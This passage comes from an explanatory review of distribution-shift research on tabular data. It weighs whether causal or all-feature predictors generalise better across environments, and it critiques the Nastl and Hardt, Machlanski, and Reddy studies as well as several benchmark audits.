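| Unemployment | 97.3% → 96.0% | 96.6% → 94.8% |
| Diabetes | 87.7% → 83.2% | 42.5% → 43.5% |

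In the first three tasks, the standard deviation of IRM's accuracy across runs was 0.00, so it almost certainly predicted the more common answer for everyone. For diabetes, the standard deviation was 36.5 percentage points in the training environments and 31.9 in the new one. These figures would result if two runs predicted that nobody had diabetes and three predicted that everybody did. If so, IRM failed to train properly, and these results are not evidence about whether invariant features generalise.

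The IRM column also suggests another explanation for the food-stamp result in the first section. If IRM always predicted that a household did not receive food stamps, then about 19% of households must have received them in the training regions and 22% in East South Central. This constant prediction loses 2.9 points of accuracy in the new region, close to the neural network's loss of 2.7. Receipt may be harder to predict there because the rate is closer to 50%, even if the relation between the features and receipt is the same.

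Measuring accuracy alone can also miss a change in that relation. In the earlier job-market example, the probability that a low-income household received food stamps fell from 62.5% to 53% in the new state. The old probability estimate was too high there, but "receives food stamps" was still the best guess, so no other rule based on income would have been more accurate.

Nastl and Hardt repeated their analysis with *balanced accuracy*, which averages the accuracy on positive cases and the accuracy on negative cases, so that a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%. Their findings held, so the advantage of using all features does not depend on a metric that favours predicting the majority label.

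### An exception and an incomplete explanation

To check whether mistakes in sorting the features affected the results, Nastl and Hardt removed causal features one at a time, added single features to the arguably causal group and tried 500 random subsets for each task. These checks required about 460,000 more models. Almost no subset did significantly better than the full set of features. If a single feature did serious harm, the comparison would probably have revealed it, because many random subsets would have left it out. A harmful combination of features would be much harder to find, especially among 7,491 features.

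The exception was ASSISTments, where the task is to predict whether a student answers a question correctly. All the feature subsets that did better in the new environment left out the skill that the question tests, such as rounding. This skill is clearly a cause of the outcome, so the one case where dropping a feature helped does not support the causal approach. Nastl and Hardt do not explain this result. One possible explanation is that the difficulty of a rounding question depends on whether the class has already covered rounding, which would be a hidden cause that varies between schools.

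Nastl and Hardt consider their results compatible with the theory, but conclude that its assumptions are unlikely to hold in data like these. They say proponents of causal methods should provide real benchmarks where the methods succeed. They also point out that causal effects themselves often differ between places. For example, smaller classes may have improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee but did so much less in California.

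They offer a partial explanation for why models that use all features succeed. If every environment is a positive reweighting of the others, they say, the classifier that makes the fewest errors in one makes the fewest in all. This is true if the weights depend only on the features, or if the features determine the label, but not in general. In the influenza example, tripling the weight of patients with influenza and multiplying everyone else's by 7/9 produces the outbreak. The probability of influenza given a fever then rises from 47% to 77%, so the best guess changes. Hidden-confounder shift can have the same effect.

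### Are the "causal" features stable?

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, argue that the experiment did not really test causal predictors. They looked at Nastl and Hardt's plots of concept shift by feature for three tasks with some of the largest differences in performance: income, public health insurance and voting. Many features that Nastl and Hardt had classified as causal or arguably causal had the largest concept shifts. These included place of birth and race for income, and age, personal income and difficulties with memory or sight for health insurance. Many of the other features had little or no concept shift.

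Machlanski and colleagues infer that either Nastl and Hardt misclassified the features or hidden variables confounded them. This is plausible, but the mechanism may instead differ between environments, as with class sizes, or a hidden cause of the target alone may have changed. A measure calculated for one feature at a time can also show a shift because another recorded cause has a different distribution. Place of birth might be an example if its relation to income depends on how many people moved for work, which their occupations partly indicate.

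They support their argument with a simulation, in which

$$y = ax + s\,b^\top r + \text{noise}.$$

Here $x$ is called the causal feature and $r$ the non-causal features. The training data had $s = 1$, and one of the two tests had $s = -1$. In that test, a regression on $x$ alone outperformed a regression on all the features.

However, $r$ appears in the equation for the target, so it is a direct cause in this simulation, and changing $s$ changes the target's mechanism. If $x$ and $r$ are independent, $b^\top r$ has mean 0 and variance $q$, and the noise has variance 1, then the risk is $1 + s^2q$ for the regression on $x$ alone and $1 + (1-s)^2q$ for the regression on everything. Leaving out $r$ therefore helps only if $s$ is below $1/2$, so the effect of $r$ must lose more than half its strength. The simulation shows that a model can do better without inputs whose effects reverse, but it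 doesn't show how non-causal features behave when a hidden confounder shifts.

Machlanski and colleagues make two broader points that do not depend on the simulation. A non-causal relation can be stable across all the environments in a study even if it would fail elsewhere, and a badly measured cause may predict worse than a well-measured effect. Both points help to explain why using all the features worked.

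A more direct approach would be to identify which relations changed. *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (Lyu, Turcan and Wilder, 2025) proposes a method for tabular data that attributes the loss of performance under concept shift to a small set of features. The method could test whether the supposed causes are responsible for the loss on these tasks, but it would not by itself distinguish a shift in a hidden confounder from a changed mechanism.

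### Does finding every kind of shift show hidden confounding?

Reddy and colleagues attribute Nastl and Hardt's result to hidden confounding. The previous section showed that the equality at the centre of Reddy and colleagues' theory is false, but their experiments are separate evidence. They used eight TableShift datasets and the same groups of features as Nastl and Hardt. The next table gives the average accuracy in new environments.

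| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Group DRO | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| IRM | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| V-REx | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

These figures come from the May 2025 preprint and also appear in the slides by Abbavaram and colleagues for the 2026 conference version. XGBoost, an ensemble of decision trees, had the highest accuracy with every group of features. It gained 6.8 points from the arguably causal features and only 0.3 from adding the rest. Three of the other four methods did slightly worse with all features than with the arguably causal ones. Because most of the improvement came from features that may well be causes, the table is weak evidence that proxies help.

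The comparison between methods is also rough, because each result is an average over five random choices of settings. Group DRO's accuracy in the *training* environments fell from 83.8% to 78.4% when it received all the features, although a well-trained model should not get worse there with more information. With tuned settings on five of the datasets, the neural network reached 80.9% in new environments, Group DRO 79.6% and IRM 65.5%. The IRM average includes the apparently constant predictions described above.

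Reddy and colleagues treat the presence of every kind of shift as a sign of hidden confounding. The next table gives some of their measurements in bits. The last column is a check based on the identity from the previous section, concept shift = label shift − covariate shift + variation.

| Dataset | Covariate shift | Label shift | Variation | Concept shift, reported | Concept shift, from the other three |
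|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food stamps | 0.108 | 0.030 | 0.126 | 2.118 | 0.048 |
| Income | 0.147 | 0.075 | 0.168 | 2.059 | 0.096 |
| Diabetes | 0.022 | 0.048 | 0.032 | 2.132 | 0.058 |
| ASSISTments | 0.306 | 0.260 | 0.293 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Seven of the eight concept shifts that Reddy and colleagues report are impossible. Concept shift is the information that the environment adds about the target, so it can't exceed 1 bit for a yes-or-no target. The seven values lie between 1.88 and 2.13, although the preprint mentions the 1-bit maximum elsewhere. Reddy and colleagues also report that all the measures differ significantly from zero. They tested this with estimates from ten random subsets of the data, which can show that the estimates are consistently above zero but can't reveal an error that affects all ten in the same way.

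The last column suggests much smaller concept shifts, but it is only as reliable as the other three estimates, which come from the same software, a toolbox called npeet. The code that Reddy and colleagues released with the conference version still uses npeet.

The faulty measure matters most for the argument because, in the earlier comparison of graphs, a shift in $U$ under the unconfounded graph $U \to X \to Y$ changes the other three distributions but not $P(Y \mid X)$. Even an accurately measured change in $P(Y \mid X)$ would not establish hidden confounding, because a changed mechanism or a hidden cause of only the target could also produce it.

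Reddy and colleagues also checked how often each measure moved in the expected direction when they added features. For XGBoost, concept shift did so in 89% of comparisons. This would fit the idea that the added features act as proxies for a hidden confounder, but the result relies on the same estimates of concept shift.

### Benchmarks where the shortcut still works

Pooled training may also succeed because the usual benchmarks don't test it hard enough. On many of them, models that are more accurate in the training environments are also more accurate in the new one, a pattern called *accuracy on the line*. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Koyejo and colleagues (2025) argue that this pattern arises because the benchmarks lack the kind of shift that makes spurious correlations harmful. A *spurious correlation* here is an unstable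 relation that a model can use as a shortcut, such as the link between pastures and cows. They audited leading datasets and found the pattern in most.

Suppose a model can correctly identify an animal from its shape in 75% of photographs in every country, and from the background in 90% of the training photographs. In a new country, a model that relies on the background is more accurate than one that relies on shape as long as accuracy from the background stays above 75%, so the correlation can weaken considerably before the shortcut becomes a disadvantage.

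*Spawrious* (2023), which introduces an image benchmark with controlled spurious correlations, makes a similar criticism of earlier datasets. In one collection of satellite images, the test pictures were taken several years after the training pictures, but this time gap does not reverse the correlations from training. Two other popular datasets contain spurious correlations but no unseen environment.

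Averages over a test set can also hide failures. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that searches test sets for groups of cases where accuracy on the line no longer holds. In the photograph example, suppose the background indicates the correct label in 90% of ordinary pictures but only 10% of unusual ones, and a tenth of the test pictures are unusual. The model that uses the background gets 90% of the unusual pictures wrong, yet its overall accuracy is 82%, compared with 75% for the model that uses shape.

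Searching a large test set for cases where a pattern fails will usually turn up some by chance, so a group of these cases is informative only if they have something meaningful in common. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues report that the cases in the groups they found do have something meaningful in common.

A separate question is how common harmful shifts are outside benchmarks. In Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, Salaudeen says that models need to be more robust to spurious correlations in some critical situations. Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, suggest that spurious correlations may do less damage in practice. They found that label errors made pooled training more reliant on spurious correlations and that several specialised methods resisted this in synthetic experiments, but this resistance did not necessarily improve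 performance on real benchmarks.

*Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) treats the failure of pooled training as a requirement for a valid benchmark. That makes sense for comparing methods that are supposed to resist spurious correlations, but benchmarks chosen this way cannot be used to estimate how often real shifts cause pooled training to fail.

### Where causal and invariant methods did better

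The clearest successes come from data in which the experimenters reversed a correlation. In coloured handwritten digits, random label errors limit accuracy based on shape to 75%, while colour predicts the label well in training but is usually wrong in the test environment. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports at most 10.5% test accuracy for pooled training and the competing methods, far below the 50% expected from random guessing. The paper's own method, which balances the training data to weaken the link between colour and label, reached 69.7%. Such methods can therefore work when the shortcut reverses, but in this task it is already fairly clear that colour is the unstable feature.

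The gains were smaller on medical data. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) added spurious correlations to clinical data and reversed them in the test environment. Domain generalisation methods significantly outperformed pooled training only when the correlation was extreme. Even then, they performed much worse than pooled training did on the original data.

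*Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) uses independence conditions from an assumed causal graph to separate stable from unstable parts of the input. On real datasets, the method was only competitive on average across environments but had the highest accuracy in the worst one, which is roughly what the worst-case argument for invariant predictors implies. In the paper's experiments, choosing a model by how well it satisfied the independence conditions also worked better than choosing it by validation accuracy, the method Nastl and Hardt used.

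Nastl and Hardt mention promising results for causal methods on photographs of wild animals and of urban scenes. They also suggest two medical tasks with tabular data where such methods may help. One is to predict deaths from pneumonia outside hospitals. A model trained on hospital patients learns who dies *despite* treatment, so its predictions can be badly wrong for people who do not receive it. The other is to predict deaths in hospital across a change in the clinical information system, which may alter how staff record many features without altering the patients' illnesses.

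Salaudeen, Koyejo and colleagues recommend looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic. Mazaheri and colleagues used the COVID-19 pandemic this way in their income study, with mixed results.

### Boosting and pre-trained models for tables

If pooled training is hard to beat, the choice of model may matter more than using a method designed for distribution shift. *Boosting for Predictive Sufficiency*, the 2026 follow-up to Reddy and colleagues' work, reports that boosted trees such as XGBoost perform robustly in synthetic and real experiments with hidden confounding. The paper proposes that boosting implicitly finds suitable environments, but it also lists explanations that do not involve environments, including lower variance, better handling of missing variables and feature selection. High accuracy in new environments is not enough to establish which of these is responsible, particularly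 as XGBoost also had the highest accuracy in the training environments in Reddy and colleagues' tests.

Tabular *foundation models* are neural networks that developers pre-train on many datasets, often artificial ones. Given a new table in which some cases are labelled, such a model predicts the remaining labels without further training. In December 2024, Helli, Schnurr and colleagues published *Drift-Resilient TabPFN*, which presents a version designed for shifting distributions. They say that no earlier method had significantly outperformed ordinary supervised learning, which ignores such shifts, and that the gains for tabular data had been especially small.

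A pre-trained model also can't distinguish more variable hardship from a noisier proxy when the two produce identical feature data. But it can learn which kind of change was more common in its training datasets and weight the proxy accordingly. Whether that helps in a new state depends on how closely the changes there resemble those in the training datasets.
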